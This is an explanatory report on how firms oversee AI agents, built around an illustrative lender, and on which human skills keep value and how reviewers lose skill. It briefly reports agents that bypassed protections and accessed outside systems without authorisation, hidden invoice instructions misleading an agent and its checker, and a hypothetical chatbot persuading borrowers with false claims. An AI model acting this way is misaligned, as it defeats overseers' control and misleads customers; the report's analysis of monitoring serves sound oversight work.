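| Approve each action | 83 hours, at 15 seconds an action | A wrong action before it happens | Mistakes that show only across several steps |
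| Approve a plan for each invoice | 17 hours, at a minute a plan | A wrong approach, such as paying before delivery | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Monitor and interrupt | 20 hours, at about an hour a working day | Unusual totals and repeated payments | Single errors that look normal |
| Check the finished work before payment | 33 hours, at two minutes an invoice | A wrong amount, order or supplier | Emails the agent has already sent |

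Approving each action takes the most time. It probably feels the safest, but 15 seconds isn't long enough to open the invoice, and a person who gets 20,000 requests a month, nearly all harmless, will soon click without reading. Approving a plan is more useful for unusual tasks, such as moving 400 suppliers to a new accounting system. Invoices all follow the same plan, so Larkfield can approve it once.

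Monitoring works only if the person can react in time. An agent can send 40 payments before she notices a problem, so automatic limits have to handle fast errors. She can also check the finished work by comparing the proposed payment with the original order. This would reveal the mistake at step 3, but she has to do it before the agent sends the payment.

Larkfield can combine these methods. If 60 invoices a month need approval and each takes five minutes, the approvals take five hours. Checking a random 100 of the others before payment takes just over three more hours. The approver then gets about three requests a day and has time to phone a supplier.

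### What users do with approval requests

Anthropic's study is the best available evidence on how people's supervision of agents changes with experience. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default requires the user to approve each action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By their 750th session, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between its starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

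Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the data can't show how well they monitor. They interrupted 9 per cent of turns and may not have been watching the rest. Only 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply corrections or missing technical context, while 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

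The agent also stopped to ask users questions more often than they interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This could help Larkfield's invoice agent pass on doubtful cases, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. An agent also wouldn't ask about a decision it was wrongly confident in.

Among business customers' agents, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, so oversight was weakest where errors can compound most. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and the model sometimes misclassified actions as involving a person.

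Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the time needed to approve 20,000 invoice actions also supports it. However, the study doesn't show that monitoring catches more errors than approval does, and Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test before release. By contrast, an accountant may have to redo much of the agent's work to check it.

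The study doesn't report how often users who receive approval requests grant them. The closest independent evidence comes from open-source software, where developers submit changes as "pull requests" that others can review before accepting them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments on the whole set. Some maintainers will have read a change without leaving a comment, so the true share without human review may be lower.

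*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors who didn't own the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, even though outsiders' work would seem to need more checking. Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written changes get less attention than others. In AI research projects, people reviewed them less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no gap after weighting the results by contributor. A few very productive people may account for the original gap.

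### When agents produce more than people can review

Even careful reviewers can fall behind when agents speed up the work they check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI.

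| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and handled the increase by approving more without comment. On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

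The problem was the volume of work to review. Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written work less scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the rest to get a human review, and they took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to acceptance.

The available signs of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests accepted fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat.

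These measures are too crude to show that the lost reviews were unnecessary. They miss security incidents, slow-growing defects and code that is hard to maintain. People who read less of the code may also find fewer faults to undo. He and colleagues claim only that quality didn't suddenly drop, and they didn't test whether the AI reviewers caught the mistakes that people would have caught. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so other firms may see smaller increases in output.

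He et al. advise firms to plan review capacity along with output, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. At Larkfield, an agent that prepares loan files twice as fast will give the same five reviewers twice as many files to check. Larkfield's limit on cases per shift will then matter more than it does in a busy month.

### Letting AI check AI

An AI checker could read all 20,000 invoice actions and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Cognizant, an IT services company, already works in a similar way. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, told TechTarget that one agent may look at another's work and decide that a person must handle a transaction. Cognizant sells AI services, and Hodjat did not say how many errors this catches.

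In theory, checkers can remove most mistakes. Suppose 182 of Larkfield's 1,000 invoices contain a mistake and a checker catches 80 per cent of them, leaving about 36. If a second checker also catches 80 per cent and its misses are independent of the first's, about seven mistakes remain.

But the misses may not be independent, especially if both checkers use the same model or models with similar training. Suppose neither checker can recognise 15 per cent of the mistakes. Each can still catch 80 per cent of all mistakes by finding about 94 per cent of the others, but together they leave about 28 mistakes instead of seven. Larkfield has paid for a second checker that removes only eight more mistakes, and the reviewer may be less careful with the remaining 28 after seeing two approvals on the screen.

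The agent and its checker can also make the same errors. If the checker reads the agent's summary instead of the invoice, it will accept any mistake in the summary. If it reads the invoice, a hidden instruction that misled the agent may also mislead the checker. Using another company's model for the checker may make shared errors less likely, but an ordinary rule protects better where one is available. For example, a program that compares the account number with the supplier's record can't follow instructions in an invoice.

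False alarms also take time. If the checker flags 10 per cent of the 818 correct invoices along with the 146 mistakes it finds, a person has to review about 228 invoices. At five minutes each, that is 19 hours a month, still far less than approving every action. So a checker is probably worth using to direct people's attention, provided Larkfield tests it with seeded errors and a person keeps sampling the invoices it passes. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated code reviewers, so a firm shouldn't use one as its only check.

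### What the UK regulator expects

On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents and set out what it currently expects of firms that use them. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said in the announcement that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had questioned AI laboratories after reports that some of their agents had bypassed protections and accessed outside systems without authorisation.

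The ICO's expectations resemble the choices for the invoice agent. Legal 500 explains that the ICO wants firms to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to match its permissions and approval thresholds to the risk. It suggests registering an owner and a set purpose for each agent, and firms should be able to reconstruct what happened when an agent behaves unexpectedly. A firm that sets an agent's permissions may also become legally responsible for how the agent uses personal data, even if another company supplied the software.

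The ICO looks at the whole chain of steps in an automated decision, so human input at one point won't necessarily count as meaningful involvement. If a Larkfield employee approves only the letter that closes the self-employed applicant's file, she may never learn that the agent misjudged the tax returns. She would need to see the returns and be able to reopen the file.

The ICO also expects firms to justify any new use of personal data. If the invoice agent reads in an email that a self-employed contractor is in hospital, Larkfield can't pass this to the loan model just because the agent found it. A user's instruction to an agent also doesn't give the firm a lawful basis for everything the agent does afterwards.

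The ICO questions whether an explanation before the task begins is enough, and accepts that extra notices and approval steps during it may add friction. Some of these would help, such as a notice that the agent is about to share documents with another company. But too many could weaken oversight, because if every small step produces a notice, people will dismiss the important ones too.

These expectations come from data protection law, which already applies to agents. Malcolm (2026) reports in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that the call for evidence closed on 20 November and that the ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

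## Which human skills are argued to remain valuable

Larkfield's invoice agent does work that the firm used to pay a clerk for. As software takes over more steps like these, the firm has to decide what it should still hire and train people to do. Many published lists of "human skills" try to answer this, and nearly all of them include empathy, creativity and judgement. The lists are hard to use because they mix three different reasons for expecting a skill to keep its value. (All of Larkfield's figures in this section are illustrative.)

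### Three reasons a skill might keep its value

The simplest reason a human skill remains valuable is that AI can't do it, or does it worse than a person. A skill can also become more valuable when AI lowers the price of something used with it, much as cheap flights increased the demand for hotels. And people may want or need a person to do something regardless of what AI can do. For example, most mourners would rather hear a eulogy from a friend, even though a chatbot could write one and read it out.

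| Reason | Example at Larkfield | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't do it | Noticing that a severance payment explains a missing salary | AI does as well as people on the same cases with the same information |
| AI makes it worth more | Deciding which mistakes matter most | AI improves, but employers pay no more for the skill, or AI supplies it too |
| It has to be a person | Hearing an appeal | People who know which is which choose AI as often, or the law stops requiring a person |

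These reasons can stop being true in different ways. A claim about what AI can't do holds only for the models tested, so each result below is listed with its model. The claim that AI makes a skill more valuable gets stronger as models improve, but stops being true once they can supply the skill themselves. The claim that a person has to do the work can hold however much AI improves, but a new law or a change in people's habits can make it false.

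*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* makes a similar distinction. This 2025 study uses a language model to estimate the share of each work task in which people will keep an advantage. The estimate includes work that people do better, work that the law or an institution reserves for people, and work that loses its value if AI does it. But the study combines all three into one percentage, so a high score could mean that AI is bad at the task this year or that customers will always want a person.

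### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

The best-known version of the claim that AI makes human skills worth more comes from three University of Toronto economists, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) argues that human prediction will lose value because machines do it more cheaply, but human judgement will gain value because people use it together with prediction.

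*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) defines judgement narrowly, as working out how good or bad the result of each action would be. Its example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent, the choice is easy. But suppose software predicts a 10 per cent chance of fraud on a €200 payment. Approving it has an expected cost of 0.1 × €200 = €20. Refusing it has an expected cost of 0.9 times the cost of embarrassing an honest customer at the till. The bank should therefore refuse the payment only if that embarrassment costs less than about €22, which the bank has to judge for itself because the prediction covers only the chance of fraud. Larkfield made a judgement of this kind when it chose between €300 and €1,200 as the cost of a wrong refusal.

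The three economists reached their conclusion with a mathematical model, not with data on wages or jobs. In the model, better prediction raises the value of judgement as long as judgement isn't too difficult. But they assume in a footnote that only humans can judge, so the model isn't evidence that judgement will remain a human skill. The assumption was reasonable in 2018. Today Larkfield can use a language model to estimate how much a wrong refusal harms an applicant, and a manager's guess may not be better.

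Judgement can also become more valuable without benefiting the person who used to make the prediction. The paper discusses whether a radiologist should still weigh the risks of a biopsy once a machine reads the scan, or whether another doctor should. At Larkfield, managers decide once how much weight to give a wrong refusal, possibly without consulting the reviewer, and the software applies that weight to thousands of cases.

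In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), the same economists divide judgement in two. "Payoff judgement" means knowing what to do in a given situation. "Opportunity judgement" means noticing that something could be improved. They model the second as a worker who improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round she has a probability γ of seeing another improvement, and each improvement is worth M after subtracting the effort. The work ends when she sees nothing more to improve, and its expected value is

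V = γM / (1 − γ)

If a new tool raises M from €10 to €15, V rises from €10 to €15 for a worker with γ = 0.5 and from €40 to €60 for one with γ = 0.8. The tool is worth four times as much to the second worker, who is better at noticing what to improve.

Payoff judgement doesn't always gain in this way, because a tool may lead people to put in so much less effort that their results get worse. The economists also accept that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement, which makes their earlier work less reassuring.

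### Which part of the job the software takes

David Autor and Neil Thompson, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), doubt that a skill is safe or unsafe by itself. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation depends on whether it removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. They compare two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over:

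| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with solving problems, which takes more training. Fewer people qualified for the job, and those who did earned more. Computers also took over inventory clerks' routine tasks, such as computing prices, but those were the tasks that had required expertise. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking, which nearly anyone can do, so more people entered the job and pay fell. Thompson gave MIT's Sloan business school the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when GPS arrived.

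To test this on 303 occupations without relying on their own opinion of each job, the researchers measured expertise from the words in official task descriptions. They treated rare words that belong to a particular field as a sign of expertise. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to have rising pay and falling employment, and those that lost expert tasks tended to have the reverse.

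The study ends in 2018, before generative AI, and Autor and Thompson mention that bookkeeping jobs may instead have fallen because more productive clerks met all the demand. Still, the clerks' history shows that rising skill value doesn't guarantee job security, since about half a million accounting clerk jobs disappeared even as the clerks' remaining skills became more valuable.

### The EPOCH list

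Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon, also at MIT, started from what people can do rather than what machines can do. They grouped human capabilities under the acronym EPOCH: empathy, presence, opinion (which includes judgement and ethics), creativity and hope (which includes vision and leadership). *The EPOCH of AI* (Rigobon, 2026) gives a fuller list that adds accountability, intuition and knowing whom to ask.

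MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings* describes how researchers grouped nearly 19,000 task descriptions from a US government database into 750 clusters of similar tasks. They scored each cluster on its risk of automation, the potential for AI to help the worker, and its dependence on EPOCH capabilities, and compared the scores with changes in employment from 2016 to 2024. All five groups of capabilities were associated with growing employment, and hope had the strongest association.

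This supports the list less than it seems to. Loaiza and Rigobon call their regressions non-causal in *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other at Work* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so most of the period came before the technology that these capabilities are supposed to withstand. An ageing population also needs more nurses whatever AI can do. And the researchers chose the capabilities because they believed AI lacked them, so growth in jobs that use them doesn't test whether AI lacks them.

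Tasks in which AI could help the worker were also associated with job losses, because a firm whose staff get more done may need fewer of them. Using AI to support people may therefore not protect their jobs by itself.

Other research partly contradicts the list. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) compared thousands of computer-based tasks and found that those most exposed to AI involved creativity and personal agency. Tasks that depend on empathy, relationships or meeting in person seemed less exposed. This evidence suggests that, among the EPOCH skills, creativity is more at risk than empathy and presence.

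Loaiza and Rigobon apply their ideas to finance and point to Klarna, a Swedish payments company that moved much of its customer service to AI in 2024 and began hiring people for it again in 2025. Defenders of human work often cite the case, but it is ambiguous. A better model could lead Klarna to switch back to AI if customers disliked the service because the AI gave poor answers, but not if they wanted a person even when the answers were good.

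### What employers expect

In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey of more than 1,000 large employers with over 14 million workers, 69 per cent of employers called analytical thinking a core skill, Euronews (2025) reports. Resilience, flexibility and agility came second at 67 per cent. In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), employers expected skills in AI and big data to grow fastest in importance by 2030, and creative thinking to become more important too.

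These are expectations, and they have changed between editions. In the 2016 edition, employers expected 35 per cent of workers' skills to face disruption, compared with 44 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2025. Employers may also advertise for different skills from those they name in surveys. The World Economic Forum's *New Economy Skills* (2025) calls human skills the competitive edge of the AI age, but only 72 per cent of US job advertisements mention any.

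The same reports claim that AI can't replace these skills, but the evidence is thin. For the 2025 report, the job site Indeed had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, assess its own ability to substitute for people in more than 2,800 skills. It did not rate its capacity as very high for any of them, and it rated itself as having no capacity to substitute for people in empathy and active listening. A model's assessment of its own ability is poor evidence of what it can do, as the tests of stated confidence showed. The World Economic Forum also puts the potential for AI to transform tasks involving empathy, creativity, leadership and curiosity at only 13 per cent. It bases this on the assumption that these tasks depend on human judgement and lived experience, which is the point in dispute.

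### Framing the problem

Someone at Larkfield notices that the application form asks for monthly income, which makes no sense for a ski instructor, whose work is seasonal, and suggests asking for annual income instead. Reviewers who check one case at a time aren't asked to look for this kind of improvement. Spotting it takes opportunity judgement, and the Toronto model gives a good reason to expect this skill to become more valuable, because software makes it much cheaper to try out a new form.

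Larkfield could test whether AI can also frame problems by giving a language model and its own staff the same 500 complaints, asking each for five changes worth making, and trying the best ones. If the model's suggestions saved as much money or prevented as many wrong refusals as the staff's, Larkfield could no longer count on framing problems as a human speciality. The finding that AI-exposed tasks are often creative makes this a serious possibility.

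Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, expect the most gifted people to specialise in questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Most questions in a lender's office are closer to existing knowledge. For example, thousands of firms have already redesigned application forms.

### Domain knowledge

Some of the clearest evidence on experience comes from a study of about 5,000 customer support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. The agents worked at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to different teams at different times. The assistant used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) reports that agents solved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average with the assistant.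 Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34 per cent, while experienced, highly skilled agents hardly improved.

The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it passed on to beginners much of what the best agents knew. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Knowing the answer to a common problem was still useful but no longer scarce. Agrawal and colleagues add that judgement mattered less in this setting because mistakes had minor consequences. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they expect AI to help the most skilled people more.

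A second experiment shows where knowledge still mattered. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also ran the recruiter study, and colleagues gave tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that on 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, those with GPT-4 finished 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 per cent better. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43 per cent, and those above average by 17 per cent.

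The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. Consultants had to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes, which contained details that changed what the figures meant. About 84 per cent of consultants without AI got the right answer, but only 60 to 70 per cent of those with it.

A newer model may well solve that brand problem, so the result doesn't show that combining figures with interviews will stay a human skill. The more durable finding is that many people followed a persuasive wrong answer, even though they were trained to solve such problems and most could do so unaided.

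### Judging outputs and handling exceptions

The brand task seems to show that people who can recognise a wrong answer should, in principle, become more valuable as AI produces more answers. The benefit depends on how well they do it, and the earlier experiments on review found that people often worsen the decisions of a system that outperforms them. Firms may also respond to more output by checking less of it, as the software company that He and colleagues studied did even as its need for checking grew.

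Employers who want this skill should therefore test for it, since a certificate in using AI is much weaker evidence that a candidate has it. Larkfield could show job candidates 20 decisions, some of them wrong, and hire those who find the errors without overturning the sound decisions.

Exceptions are the standard example of what AI can't do. According to MIT Sloan, Loaiza and Rigobon argue that AI struggles to draw conclusions from small amounts of data or far outside its training data. They apply this to people whom banks have long excluded, since lenders have few records of how they repay. This is a weakness in a credit model like Larkfield's. A reviewer handling such a case can use her general knowledge of how people live.

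But a modern language model has a lot of general knowledge too. If it were shown the severance letter and the pension date, it might work out that the couple could afford their loan. Part of the banker's advantage was access to information, since the couple had told him about the payment and the system had no field for it. He would lose that advantage if the firm gave the model the same information. To find out how much skill is involved, Larkfield could give a language model everything the reviewer saw and heard in 100 unusual cases, then compare both sets of decisions with an expert panel's.

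### Persuasion

Many lists of human strengths include influencing other people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how many points the human persuaders moved the ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how many more points AI moved them.

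| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The models ranged from ChatGPT-4o to newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

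AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, less than two years after GPT-4o's self-assessment had rated AI as having no potential to replace empathy.

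The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

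This refutes the claim that AI can't match skilled people at persuading strangers in writing. The result doesn't cover phone calls, meetings or long relationships, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people they tested. It also doesn't justify handing Larkfield's sales to a chatbot, because participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both persuaded them about equally well. If a chatbot used false claims to talk a borrower into a larger loan, that would be a problem for both the borrower and Larkfield.

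### Empathy

AI can write a sympathetic reply, but people value it less when they know it came from AI. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult experience and receive a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, a 2023 chatbot built on GPT-4. The researchers separately varied what they told people about the reply's source. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, regardless of who had actually written it.

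In nine experiments with 6,282 people, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people rate a reply differently when they think a person wrote it. AI generated the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. These participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive than the others did. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling or concern. Participants who suspected that the person had used AI also gave lower ratings.

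The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) asked 556 people to rate replies to somebody else's troubles. The raters found GPT-4's replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which replies came from GPT-4. People may judge a reply differently when it is meant to comfort them.

Together, these experiments put empathy in a different row of the opening table. AI can produce the words, so the argument for using a human now depends on people wanting somebody to care about them. A better model won't change that, since the replies in Rubin's experiments were already the same. People's preference might change if those who grow up with chatbots get used to them and stop minding that a reply comes from one.

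If Larkfield wants to offer a customer in arrears human sympathy, it had better have a human call her.

### Taking responsibility

Responsibility has to be taken by a person, or at least by a firm that a court can fine, because a language model can't lose its job, pay damages or feel ashamed in front of a customer it has wronged. MIT Sloan's account of EPOCH gives a different reason, that AI struggles to grasp accountability and responsibility. But a language model can explain accountability quite well, and even a perfect understanding of the concept wouldn't make it able to bear those consequences.

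Legislation can shrink this demand quickly. When the UK relaxed its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, British lenders immediately needed fewer people to sign off on decisions, even though the models had not improved. Insurance could have a similar effect if suppliers of AI systems agreed to cover the losses their systems cause and customers were satisfied with compensation.

Willingness to take the blame is also a poor skill to be paid for, since it doesn't prevent the mistake.

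### Are few skills safe, or will people always find work?

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who are usually quoted as optimists, find that AI may completely displace routine workers in the long run if it becomes nearly as efficient as the most gifted people. Skills that looked safe have also quickly proved vulnerable to AI, and persuasion is the best-documented example.

A common argument is that people will still have work even if AI is better at everything, because computing power is limited and firms will use it where AI's advantage over people is greatest. This may be true, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If software could review as many loans as Larkfield needed, as well as its staff do and for 50 cents each, the firm would have no reason to pay €12 for a human review unless someone wanted or required one.

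The more hopeful view relies on history. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* describes research by Autor and three co-authors on jobs that didn't exist before. New kinds of work paid well because they created demand for expertise that few people had. In the United States, building factories during the Second World War seems to have moved local workers into better-paid jobs that required more expertise. On this view, automation removes old tasks while new ones keep appearing, and public policy can help create new ones.

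Whether human skills remain valuable depends mainly on who will do the new tasks. Agrawal et al. (2018) point out that a leading economic model of new work assumes that only people can do it. That assumption held in wartime factories, but it may not hold in an office where an AI agent can learn a new procedure from its manual on the first morning.

Demand for a human can also fade, as it did for lift attendants. But some demand has lasted a long time, even where machines are clearly better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still watch the human championship. Loan refusals are probably somewhere in between, because few applicants care whether a person adds up their income, but many more care whether a person hears their appeal.

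For a firm deciding what to train people in, the long-run dispute matters less than how soon each reason for valuing a skill could stop being true. Larkfield can retest what AI can't do every time it buys a new model, but it shouldn't base ten-year career plans on the results.

### What this means for Larkfield's reviewer

A ten-minute review contains several kinds of work, and they don't all depend on the same reason for employing a person.

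| Part of the review | Average minutes | Why a person does it now | What would change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and comparing documents | 4 | AI still misreads some of them | AI makes no more errors than she does on Larkfield's own files |
| Deciding whether the software is right | 2 | She is better with self-employed borrowers, and each error she catches saves money | A new model overtakes her there too |
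| Finding missing facts | 2 | She can phone, and some applicants would rather tell a person | An AI agent gets equally good answers |
| Explaining a refusal | 1 | Applicants want a person who can listen | Applicants who can choose pick the software as often |
| Making the decision and answering for it | 1 | The law may require it, and somebody has to be answerable | The law changes |

Reading documents is the largest part of the reviewers' work and the least protected from automation. If software took it over, each review would take six minutes, and three reviewers could handle the 180 cases a day that now require five. Their remaining work would be harder on average. Autor and Thompson's results suggest that the reviewers would resemble the accounting clerks, with better pay and fewer jobs. Larkfield could instead keep all five and use the extra time to phone more applicants, which would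 make sense if the calls prevented enough wrong decisions.

Suppose Larkfield went further and let software judge the cases and also collect the missing facts. The reviewer would spend two minutes on each case, reading out the software's reasons and pressing "confirm", so one person could handle all 180. Nearly anyone could do the job, so its pay would probably fall, as the inventory clerks' did. The reviewer would also no longer know enough about a case to have a good reason to change the decision. Under the ICO's draft test, her review wouldn't count as meaningful involvement, so Larkfield would also lose its legal reason for employing her.

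## Keeping people skilled enough to review

A reviewer can lose the ability to judge a case without any change to her job description. It is enough that software takes over the work through which she learned to judge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and cockpits that applies just as well to a lender's office. (Larkfield's figures are illustrative throughout.)

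### Practice disappears before the need for it

Engineers often automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable. They then leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks need skills that the operator used to get from running the process. Bainbridge points out that people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely use, and that they only acquire this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than running the process normally, even though she now has less practice.

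Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training their human operators. Larkfield's five reviewers check 500 risky approvals a month, a quarter of them wrong, so each reviewer sees about 25 software errors. If a better model sent them only 100 approvals, a tenth of them wrong, each reviewer would see two errors a month. Larkfield would make fewer mistakes, but its reviewers would get less than a tenth as much practice at finding them.

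A sensible decision can lead reviewers to lose their skills. Larkfield lets generative AI summarise bank statements, which saves reviewers four minutes a case. At first they open the statement whenever a summary looks odd. Because the summaries are nearly always right, reviewers check less and less, and after two years they have only a vague idea of what an unusual statement looks like. Then a summary counts a loan from an applicant's brother as salary. A reviewer who still read statements might have noticed that the money came from a private account, but the reviewer on this case approves the application. Nobody corrects her, because the borrower keeps up the repayments for a year and her manager sees only that reviews have become faster.

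Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand and relied on skills that their successors would never have. Larkfield's current reviewers may be good at their job because they learned it before the software arrived, so their results are weak evidence of how the next group will do.

### An accounting firm that forgot part of its job

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years, the firm had used a specialised program to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The country's tax and accounting rules treat the falling value of these assets differently, and accountants have to track the difference. The program did this for them and produced a finished tax report.

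The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they largely stopped checking them. The program could explain its calculations, but they rarely looked at the explanations. The firm relied on one "key user" to attend outside training and teach the others. One of them recalled not paying attention during the sessions.

In 2015, managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's software. The key user left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had entered the differences in depreciation, because the old program had always done it and the accountants no longer knew it was necessary. The firm had to call in consultants from the old program's supplier to correct the reports.

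Staff then taught themselves the work again. They studied the old program's manual and past calculations, read the tax rules, solved example cases in workshops and wrote their own instructions. Managers made outside courses compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as two cycles that reinforce each other. An accountant who relies on good software pays less attention, forgets how to do the work, finds it harder and so relies on the software more. Meanwhile, the firm sees good results and has no reason to insist on training. The accountants said the program worked almost perfectly, so a manager watching its error rate would have had no warning that skills were fading.

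The evidence comes from interviews, and only four of the interviewees had lost skills themselves. They described the loss from memory, and nobody had tested their skills before or after. According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the firm's accounting manager still considers automated software highly beneficial and blames complacency for the trouble. He could be right about the benefit, since seven years of saved work may outweigh two difficult years. But the firm never chose that trade-off, because it didn't know it was losing skills.

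### Experienced doctors without their AI

The most discussed measurement of skill loss at work comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

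Before they had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. After they got it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it. The measured fall was six percentage points, but the true fall could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent, no clear improvement on the original rate.

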